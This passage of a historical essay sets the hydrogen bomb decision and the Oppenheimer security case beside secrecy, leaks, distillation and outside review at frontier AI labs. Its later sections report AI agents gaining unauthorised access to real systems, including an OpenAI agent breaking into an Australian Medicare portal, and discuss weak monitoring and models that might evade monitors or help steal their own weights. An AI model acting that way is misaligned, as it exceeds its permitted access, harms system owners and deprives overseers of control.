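In November the commissioners voted three to two against the Super. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. When the *Washington Post* revealed the debate on 18 November, Truman forbade government employees and advisers to discuss it in public. He then asked Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, and Dean Acheson, by now Secretary of State, to recommend what to do.

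Johnson supported the hydrogen bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson had the deciding vote. He had worked with Oppenheimer on international control in 1946, but this time Oppenheimer could not persuade him. An associate recalled Acheson asking how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer gave up his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he told the public that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered preparations for mass production, partly because Fuchs had been exposed as a spy.

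Many of the scientists who lost the argument blamed secrecy, and the polls give them some support. Americans approved of building the hydrogen bomb by 73 percent to 18, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March that share had risen to 68 percent. An open debate might therefore have helped Fermi and Rabi's conditional proposal, though most people expected an attempt at agreement to fail. It would have done less for the committee majority's unconditional proposal.

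Better arguments probably would not have changed Truman's mind. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he complained that the military was blitzing him into the decision but seems to have had little doubt about it. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable and question whether the physicists on either side made a decisive difference. Lawrence and Teller were asking for something the military and most interested members of Congress already wanted.

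### Would the committee's advice have been safe?

The physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, later concluded that the committee had been right. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) considered what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had not. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, but it was probably less powerful than a 500-kiloton fission bomb that the Americans had tested in 1952. York argued that the Soviet test would have set off a crash programme in the United States, with better computers than in 1950. The Americans would then have had a true hydrogen bomb by about April 1956, within months of when the Soviets actually got theirs, in November 1955. He thought the Soviets would more likely have got theirs much later, without an American test to show them that a better design existed.

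York makes a good case that holding back on the hydrogen bomb would not have been a disaster, but his account gives less support to the hope of leading by example. He says both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, so Oppenheimer was probably wrong to tell Alvarez that the Soviets would refrain if the Americans did. York put the chance of preventing the bomb at much less than even, but thought the attempt was worth a small risk.

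### Livermore and the limits of refusing to work

Truman could order a hydrogen bomb, but he needed physicists to design it, and many of the best did not want to. Hans Bethe told Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was morally wrong and that he would not discuss it. Feynman turned down a pleading letter from John Wheeler, his former teacher, who was setting up a hydrogen bomb group at Princeton. Bradbury complained that Oppenheimer was only "neutral" when his encouragement might have brought in several young theorists.

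Bethe and others who had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb agreed to consult on it after the Korean War began in June 1950. That year, Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that Teller's original design would probably fail. In March 1951 Ulam and Teller proposed using radiation from a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel, which removed most of the technical objections. Bethe joined the effort because he now thought the Soviets could build the bomb too. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead, and argue afterwards about what to do with it. On 1 November 1952 the first full test, code-named Mike, released the energy of ten million tons of TNT.

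Teller and Bethe disagreed about whether the scientists who objected to the hydrogen bomb had delayed it. Teller claimed that the bomb would have come about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the work moral support in 1945. Bethe replied that the breakthrough came from an unpredictable inspiration, so more staff would not have helped. Each account suited its author, since Teller was attacking Oppenheimer's record and Bethe was defending it. Bethe's account seems closer to the truth for 1950, when the main obstacle was a bad design, although a larger group of theorists might have found out sooner how bad it was.

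Teller was unhappy at Los Alamos and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal as chairman of the commission, opposed the idea. Teller's side won, and in September 1952 the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, as a branch of Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory, with York as its first director.

A popular book soon credited Livermore with the hydrogen bomb, which infuriated scientists at Los Alamos. Bradbury announced in 1954 that his laboratory had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon. The government had therefore not needed Livermore to get around a strike by physicists, and most physicists at Los Alamos had wanted to build the bomb anyway. Livermore mattered more for later decisions, because from 1952 a government that wanted a new bomb no longer depended on one laboratory and the small circle of physicists whose opinions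 counted there. It could also go to Livermore, whose founders had successfully argued for building the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

### The case against Oppenheimer

The 1946 Act required loyalty checks for atomic work, and in 1947 Truman extended them to all federal employees. Hundreds of people came under scrutiny in the Red Scare, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *US Restores J. Robert Oppenheimer's Security Clearance After 68 Years*. Some had been prominent in the scientists' movement. In 1948 a House committee called the physicist Edward Condon, who had advised McMahon on the Act, one of the weakest links in atomic security. Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the wartime project, lost his university post in 1949 after admitting that he had been a communist.

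Oppenheimer's opponents first tried to remove him quietly. In the spring of 1952 four chemists wrote to Truman to try to stop Oppenheimer's reappointment to the General Advisory Committee. They included Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilárd to see Byrnes in 1945, and Farrington Daniels, who had run the Met Lab poll. Teller told the FBI that he hoped Oppenheimer would lose all his military advisory work, though he did not think him disloyal. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge run out that summer. Conant wrote in his diary that he was leaving "a bad business now threatening to become really bad".

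Oppenheimer remained a consultant with access to secrets. In July 1953 Strauss became chairman of the commission under President Eisenhower, and after the Soviet test in August, Strauss sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November William Borden, formerly McMahon's chief aide, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden's evidence included Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets while officials investigated the accusation.

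Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded the Szilárd petition as Groves's deputy, was now the commission's general manager and signed the charges against Oppenheimer. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, kept opposing it after Truman's decision and discouraged others from working on it. Oppenheimer refused to resign and asked for a hearing, which a three-member board held in April and May 1954.

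Roger Robb, the board's lawyer, used the committee's secret 1949 report to cross-examine Oppenheimer. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. Robb asked whether the statement he signed had said that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer admitted that it had. Robb also produced a letter from Seaborg, a member who had been absent, to challenge Oppenheimer's claim that the committee had been unanimous. Oppenheimer had written the report because the commission asked for advice, and he now had to defend its wording while Robb used it as evidence about his character.

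All eight witnesses against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, according to Galison and Bernstein. But five other early supporters of the bomb, including John von Neumann and Karl Compton, testified in his favour. Teller probably did the most damage. He said he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more".

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. At the end of June the commission upheld the result four to one. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the bomb project in 1945, dissented. The commission's majority said Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and based its decision on his associations and defects of character.

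The commission's stated reasons had some basis, since Oppenheimer had lied to security officers. But the commission had cleared him in 1947 knowing most of the same facts. Since then, the hydrogen bomb dispute had taken place, and the political climate and the commission's chairman had changed. His advice on the hydrogen bomb was probably not enough on its own for him to lose his clearance, but without it there might well have been no hearing.

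In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the government vacated the 1954 decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) said the decision had resulted from "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". The order corrected the record without retrying the original charges.

### What it cost other advisers

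Rabi told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary, saying "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire within days of the commission's vote. But if the commission had only stopped consulting him, another department or a later President could still have asked for his opinion. Withdrawing his clearance prevented that. He could still write and lecture, but he could no longer see the facts he needed to argue with officials about weapons.

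All the government's nuclear advisers depended on clearances in the same way. In 1950 Strauss told the head of the FBI that the Fuchs case would make other physicists "very careful of what they say publicly", and he evidently saw this as an advantage. It is hard to measure how many advisers became more careful after 1954, because people who keep quiet leave few records. Even Lawrence, who was on the winning side, had reason to be cautious. He missed the hearing because of illness, but he was also worried about offending Oppenheimer's supporters and losing the commission's money for his laboratory.

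Teller kept his access to officials but lost many of his friends. In a July 1954 letter to Strauss, quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, he said he had made "a grave mistake" in implying that a man's opinion could make him a security risk. Strauss and Robb talked him out of publishing an explanation.

The government kept some advisers who had disagreed with it. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, and both he and Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and went on advising Eisenhower. Both had consulted on the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided to build it. Officials could tolerate objections from people who helped anyway. They also had less to fear from losing an adviser, because scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Princeton had shown that others would do the work.

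### Fallout, Pugwash and the test ban

Scientists without clearances could still campaign in public, and in March 1954 the American Castle Bravo test in the Pacific gave them an issue. Its fallout covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. International protests worried Eisenhower, who told his advisers in May that the world might think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He seriously considered proposing a halt to tests. In June, a few days before the commission ruled on Oppenheimer, he reluctantly gave up the idea because Strauss, the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs opposed it. The committee had warned in 1949 that the hydrogen bomb would damage America's reputation, but no President worried about this until the protests.

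In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had refused to join Szilárd's publication pact in 1939, and Joseph Rotblat. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle disputes peacefully and called for a conference of scientists. The conference took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Its 22 participants came from both sides of the Cold War and included Szilárd, Rabinowitch and Weisskopf. For many years Rotblat ran the organisation that grew out of the conference, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it.

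People at the Pugwash conferences spoke for themselves, not for their governments, so they could try out proposals without committing anyone. Their best-known technical contribution came in 1962, when American and Soviet participants suggested sealed automatic stations that would detect underground explosions without needing foreign staff on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up a version of the idea that December. But negotiations for a complete test ban failed in 1963 because the two governments could not agree on how many inspections each year would be enough.

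In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 control posts to detect nuclear tests. Teller and Lawrence opposed a test ban, telling Eisenhower in 1957 that more testing could produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. Teller later promoted the theory that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity. Livermore thus gave opponents of a ban their own experts, and Eisenhower had to choose between scientists who disagreed.

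The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. In 1949, Fermi and Rabi had proposed checking a pledge in much the same way.

Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of it to the worldwide protest movement. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that contacts between scientists, including those at Pugwash, influenced Soviet policy. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and both wanted a quick agreement.

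The treaty's terms match the protesters' concerns most closely, since it banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed the rest. But scientists were among the protesters. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. These scientists helped build public support for a treaty, while the experts at Geneva and Pugwash helped governments understand what they could verify. Neither group could have produced a treaty without Kennedy and Khrushchev.

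The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Teller testified against it and York for it. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and to continue testing underground. Most nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty came into force.

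## Secrecy and leaks at frontier AI labs

American physicists stopped publishing on fission about eighteen months after its discovery because they feared a German bomb. AI researchers published freely for much longer. In 2017 eight researchers at Google described the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, in a paper that anyone could read and build on. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it promised that it would encourage its staff to publish and that it would share any patents with the world.

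Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a private email in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with another founder, Elon Musk. By then the leading companies were withholding a good deal of information.

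| Date | Company | What it withheld | Main reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | The full GPT-2 model, for nine months | Misuse, such as fake news |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | The weights of GPT-3, though it published the model's size and design | Revenue, and control over misuse |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | The size, design, data and training method of GPT-4 | Competition and safety |
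| March 2023 | Anthropic | Research that would make models more capable | Avoiding a faster race |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | "Strategic" papers on generative AI, for six months (as the Financial Times reported) | Competition |

Company leaders imposed this secrecy without a government order. Some were scientists, as Szilárd and Breit were in 1940. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to be so open. But the physicists who held back papers in 1940 gave up credit, whereas a company that holds back its methods protects its revenue. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight a company gives to safety, since one that cared only about competition would publish just as little.

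Some companies have also brought back compartmentalization. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Groves had similar rules on the Manhattan Project, but he could also threaten people with the Espionage Act.

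The First Amendment would make it harder for the government to impose secrecy on American AI research, a problem Congress largely ignored when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but they think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Courts would presume that a ban on publishing research was unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. On this reading, the government could restrict the release of a finished model more easily than it could stop a researcher from explaining how to train one.

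### Weights, methods and the knowledge that something works

Model weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take, because whoever has them can run the model without paying for training, the most expensive part of the work. The thief would still need computers to run the model. The owner would keep its own copy of the weights and might not notice the theft. The nearest wartime counterpart is the finished bomb with its plutonium, though it is a poor one because nobody could copy plutonium. Fuchs's papers saved the Soviet Union some design work, but it still had to build its own reactors.

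Los Alamos had to watch its staff, but Anthropic also has to consider that a model might help to steal itself, which plutonium could not do. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists model weight security among the measures that can block harmful actions by Anthropic's own models.

Algorithmic secrets correspond to the implosion design, or to Szilárd's discovery that the uranium in a reactor should sit in separate lumps. They can be short enough to explain in a conversation, and employees still know them after changing jobs. On their own they are worth less than weights, since a rival still needs chips to use them, much as Kurchatov needed uranium. Mark and Scher make nearly the same comparison, likening chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

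The knowledge that something is possible is the hardest to protect. Ord compares a government's decision to fund a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only those who bid enough get anything. A government that did not know the price might spend a fortune and get nothing. Hiroshima removed much of that risk for other governments by showing that a bomb could be built. An AI company does the same for its rivals whenever it launches a successful model, and it cannot earn money from a model whose existence it hides.

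When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it said that results improved with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with more time to think before answering. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, and published the model's weights and a description of its training.

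### Documented leaks and thefts

The clearest criminal case concerns stolen information about computing infrastructure rather than model weights or training methods. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and, according to prosecutors, took more than a thousand. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that connect thousands of them into one machine for training models. They were closer to plans of Oak Ridge than to the design of the atomic bomb. Ding was meanwhile working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

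Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. Prosecutors said he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. He copied material for about a year before Google, one of the world's most experienced technology companies, caught him. Fuchs and Hall spied out of political conviction, but Ding hoped to build a business, so a security officer looking for ideologues would have missed him.

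The best-documented leaks of weights involve models that a company had already shared with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about two weeks somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of a model that Mistral had supplied for early testing. These cases provide little evidence of how well companies guard weights that never leave their own computers.

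A hacker got inside OpenAI in early 2023. According to The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, the intruder read employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed that no foreign government was involved. The public learned of this leak of algorithmic secrets from the Times report, more than a year after the breach.

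Disputes over staff are harder to judge. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied its secrets before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had obtained or used the secrets. The judge allowed xAI to file a new complaint.

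It is difficult to prove that a departing engineer took trade secrets, because engineers may legally take their general skills to a new employer, and those skills are hard to separate from the secrets they remember. California, where most of these companies are based, also does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Groves faced mass departures only when the war ended, but frontier AI labs regularly lose people to direct competitors.

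### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model without infiltrating the company. Distillation means sending a model many questions, collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models and describe large-scale copying of this kind as theft.

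The largest published accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

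Anthropic based these claims on its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It also used the claims to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, a policy it already supported. The numbers of accounts and exchanges are specific enough to take seriously, but they do not show how much the copying helped. Claude's answers can teach another model how Claude writes code or works through a problem, but they do not include the weights or the training method, and the imitator still needs a capable model to start from.

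Distillation has no good wartime counterpart because the Manhattan Project had no customers. A frontier AI lab sells answers to millions of strangers, some of whom may be working for its rivals. It can watch for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but it still has to give its customers useful answers.

### What the labs say about their own security

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its most capable models. It reported more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights of a large model are a big file, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. The limits do little to protect algorithmic secrets, which might fit in a short message.

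Anthropic said these measures were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers. They did not cover the most capable state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders. Fuchs would have fallen outside the standard both as an insider and as an agent of a foreign intelligence service.

### Testing Ord's estimate

Ord infers that even if an AI group matched the security of Los Alamos, key ideas would still reach rivals about as quickly as they did in the war, "roughly 2 months to 2 years after the breakthrough is made". He gives no calculation for this range, but readers can check it roughly against the wartime dates.

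| Idea | When the Americans or British had it | When the Soviet programme learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uranium bomb is feasible | July 1941 | Between September and the end of 1941 | 2 to 5 months |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| Implosion could be useful | April 1943, when Los Alamos first discussed it | March 1945 | 23 months |
| The design of the implosion bomb | July 1945, when it was first tested | Between June and October 1945 | 3 months at most |

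Ord's range fits three of the four, though the last may have leaked before the test. The exception is plutonium, which took almost three years. The result also depends on the starting date. Los Alamos did not make implosion its main effort until the summer of 1944, and counting from then would shorten that interval from 23 months to about seven.

Only the two implosion entries are evidence about security at Los Alamos. The news about the uranium bomb and plutonium probably leaked in Britain, so it is evidence about the whole Allied programme, including its weakest points. The whole programme may be the better comparison for a company with many suppliers, offices and customers, but the entries don't show that Los Alamos itself leaked at this rate.

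Ord raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully. It had an unusually large network and could recruit from communist societies at Western universities. He replies that new ideological commitments, such as a belief in open technology, might also produce leakers. The AI cases so far offer little support for this, since Ding wanted a business and the other disputes are mostly about jobs and competition. But rivals can hire staff who move freely between labs and study models that anyone can query, two channels that Soviet intelligence never had, so ideas might well spread quickly without ideologically motivated leakers.

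### The open-weight lag

The best current data on how far behind rivals are comes from open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

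The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, so benchmarks that use them may understate the lag.

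All of these figures are within Ord's range, but they do not confirm his estimate, because he estimated how long ideas take to leak and Raschka measured how long rivals take to release a finished product. These times were far apart in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union needed almost four years to turn the implosion design into a bomb. An AI company that already has the chips can use a new idea far sooner.

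The lag also doesn't show how a rival caught up. Anthropic accused Moonshot, among other companies, of distillation, but Moonshot's 64-day lag and the longer lag for Amazon's Ergo don't measure how much either company stole, if anything. Moonshot's researchers could also have read published papers, hired people with relevant experience, found the same methods themselves, or reached the same score by a different method.

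The history of plutonium shows that inferring a leak from how quickly a rival catches up can be misleading. German physicists worked out plutonium's value on their own within about two months of the Americans, while the Soviet Union took almost three years and relied on spies. Someone who knew only the dates would probably have accused the Germans of spying.

DeepSeek's R1 raised the same problem. By Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind, the time between the announcement of o1 and the release of R1. In January 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Within days OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. Both statements may be true. Investigators would need DeepSeek's internal records and OpenAI's account logs to find out how much independent discovery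 and distillation each contributed. Historians of the bomb waited about fifty years for comparable evidence, which came from decoded cables and the KGB's files.

The figures could also understate the lag because, as Raschka points out, companies may reach a score privately before they release the model. Open-weight models are only the visible part of the competition, though, and rivals with closed models may be closer behind.

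Ord concluded from his estimate that if rivals are always close behind, a leading company cannot build very powerful AI first and then use its lead to work out how to control it. Safety research would have to happen alongside the rest of the work. This holds whether rivals stole the ideas or had them independently, because a lead of a few months is short either way. The cause matters more for deciding how to respond, since better security would lengthen the lead only if rivals are catching up through stolen ideas rather than their own research.

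Ord also suggests why companies that are behind can be more open. The Soviet programme was much less secretive than the American one, perhaps because it had less to lose. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his way to its Moscow laboratory, a child in the street told him that it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". Similarly, Moonshot and Amazon lose less by publishing their models' weights than the leading company would.

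### What outsiders can judge

Companies could keep their training methods secret and still let outsiders judge how dangerous a model is, but they also withhold some of the relevant evidence. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks from its models, but removes some passages. It gives fuller versions to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the two versions can leave different impressions.

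*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The three METR researchers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

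This is an unusually direct test because the reviewers read material that the public could not see. That material lowered their opinion of monitoring, one of the company's main safeguards, but did not change their view of the overall risk. A reader of the public version would therefore have reached roughly the right conclusion, but with too much confidence in the monitoring. That overconfidence could matter a great deal with a more capable model, because the company would have to rely on its safeguards.

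Anthropic could have removed any part of METR's review or stopped its publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Readers still had to take METR's word for this, and they might not have heard of a review that the company had blocked.

The terms had improved by the next review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive data beyond the report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold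 for AI that speeds up AI research.

Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling records for METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case that the company had not known about. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

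The most obvious reason for companies to withhold evidence is to protect intellectual property, since a detailed account of how a company trains and monitors its models would help competitors. Anthropic also left some details out of its August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. This precaution is sensible because future models learn from text on the internet, and a model that had read how its monitors worked might be better at avoiding them.

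These reasons justify some omissions, but companies have an interest in applying them broadly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Otherwise the public cannot tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. She adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward. Secrecy that protects a company's methods can therefore keep useful safety techniques from its rivals. Cotra, who works with METR, concedes that complete openness is impossible and that METR did not publish its prompts or code after investigating an incident involving OpenAI.

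Unlike Groves, Anthropic has let some outsiders see part of the evidence and publish their disagreement, though it still decides how much they see.

### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

Governments, like the public, can learn of incidents at AI labs late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

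Documents released in parliament show when each part of the delay occurred. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. So the company may not have known about it for up to 54 days. It then took another 29 days to write to the Australians, emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public on 10 September. Staff there opened the email about a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

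The first part of the delay was a failure of monitoring. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that its agent had found a weakness in a government system that others might also find. Its email said it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records, but the Australians could not check this claim or repair the portal until they knew about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

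Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". OpenAI had been free to choose when to tell Australia and which inbox to use, but under the planned law a company that waited a month could face a significant penalty.

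## What AI researchers have been able to influence, 2018 to 2026

Employees of frontier AI labs can learn of a problem well before any government does, as OpenAI's security team did with the Medicare breach. Since 2018 they have also published open letters, talked to reporters about matters that were not confidential, and left for competitors, all options that the Met Lab's scientists lacked.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

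Project Maven was a Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, and most of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. That April, staff sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, roughly one in twenty of the parent company's workforce. The signatories included dozens of senior engineers, and about a dozen employees resigned.

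In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and within a week it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The staff had won most of what they asked for. The concession cost Google fairly little, since executives put the contract's value at $9 million, though leaked emails showed that some expected it to grow much larger.

The Defense Department continued Maven without Google. The software company Palantir took over much of the work and in 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years but had little visible effect on what the military could do.

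### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

The AI industry's most successful staff letter was about who ran a company, not about limiting the technology. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a board member. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The threat worked because the board could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

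The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signers, all current or former employees of frontier AI labs. Eleven came from OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and The Hill reported that six signed anonymously. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not retaliate against people who spoke out.

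*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released other former employees from similar promises. This was a real gain, but it came from Kokotajlo's refusal and the reporting on it, a few weeks before the letter. The letter's wider demands still depended on the companies' goodwill or on new laws.

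### Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company permit every lawful use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

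Staff at Anthropic's competitors took its side. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. By early March, almost 900 people had signed it, most of them at Google and many anonymously. A smaller group that included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, supported Anthropic in court.

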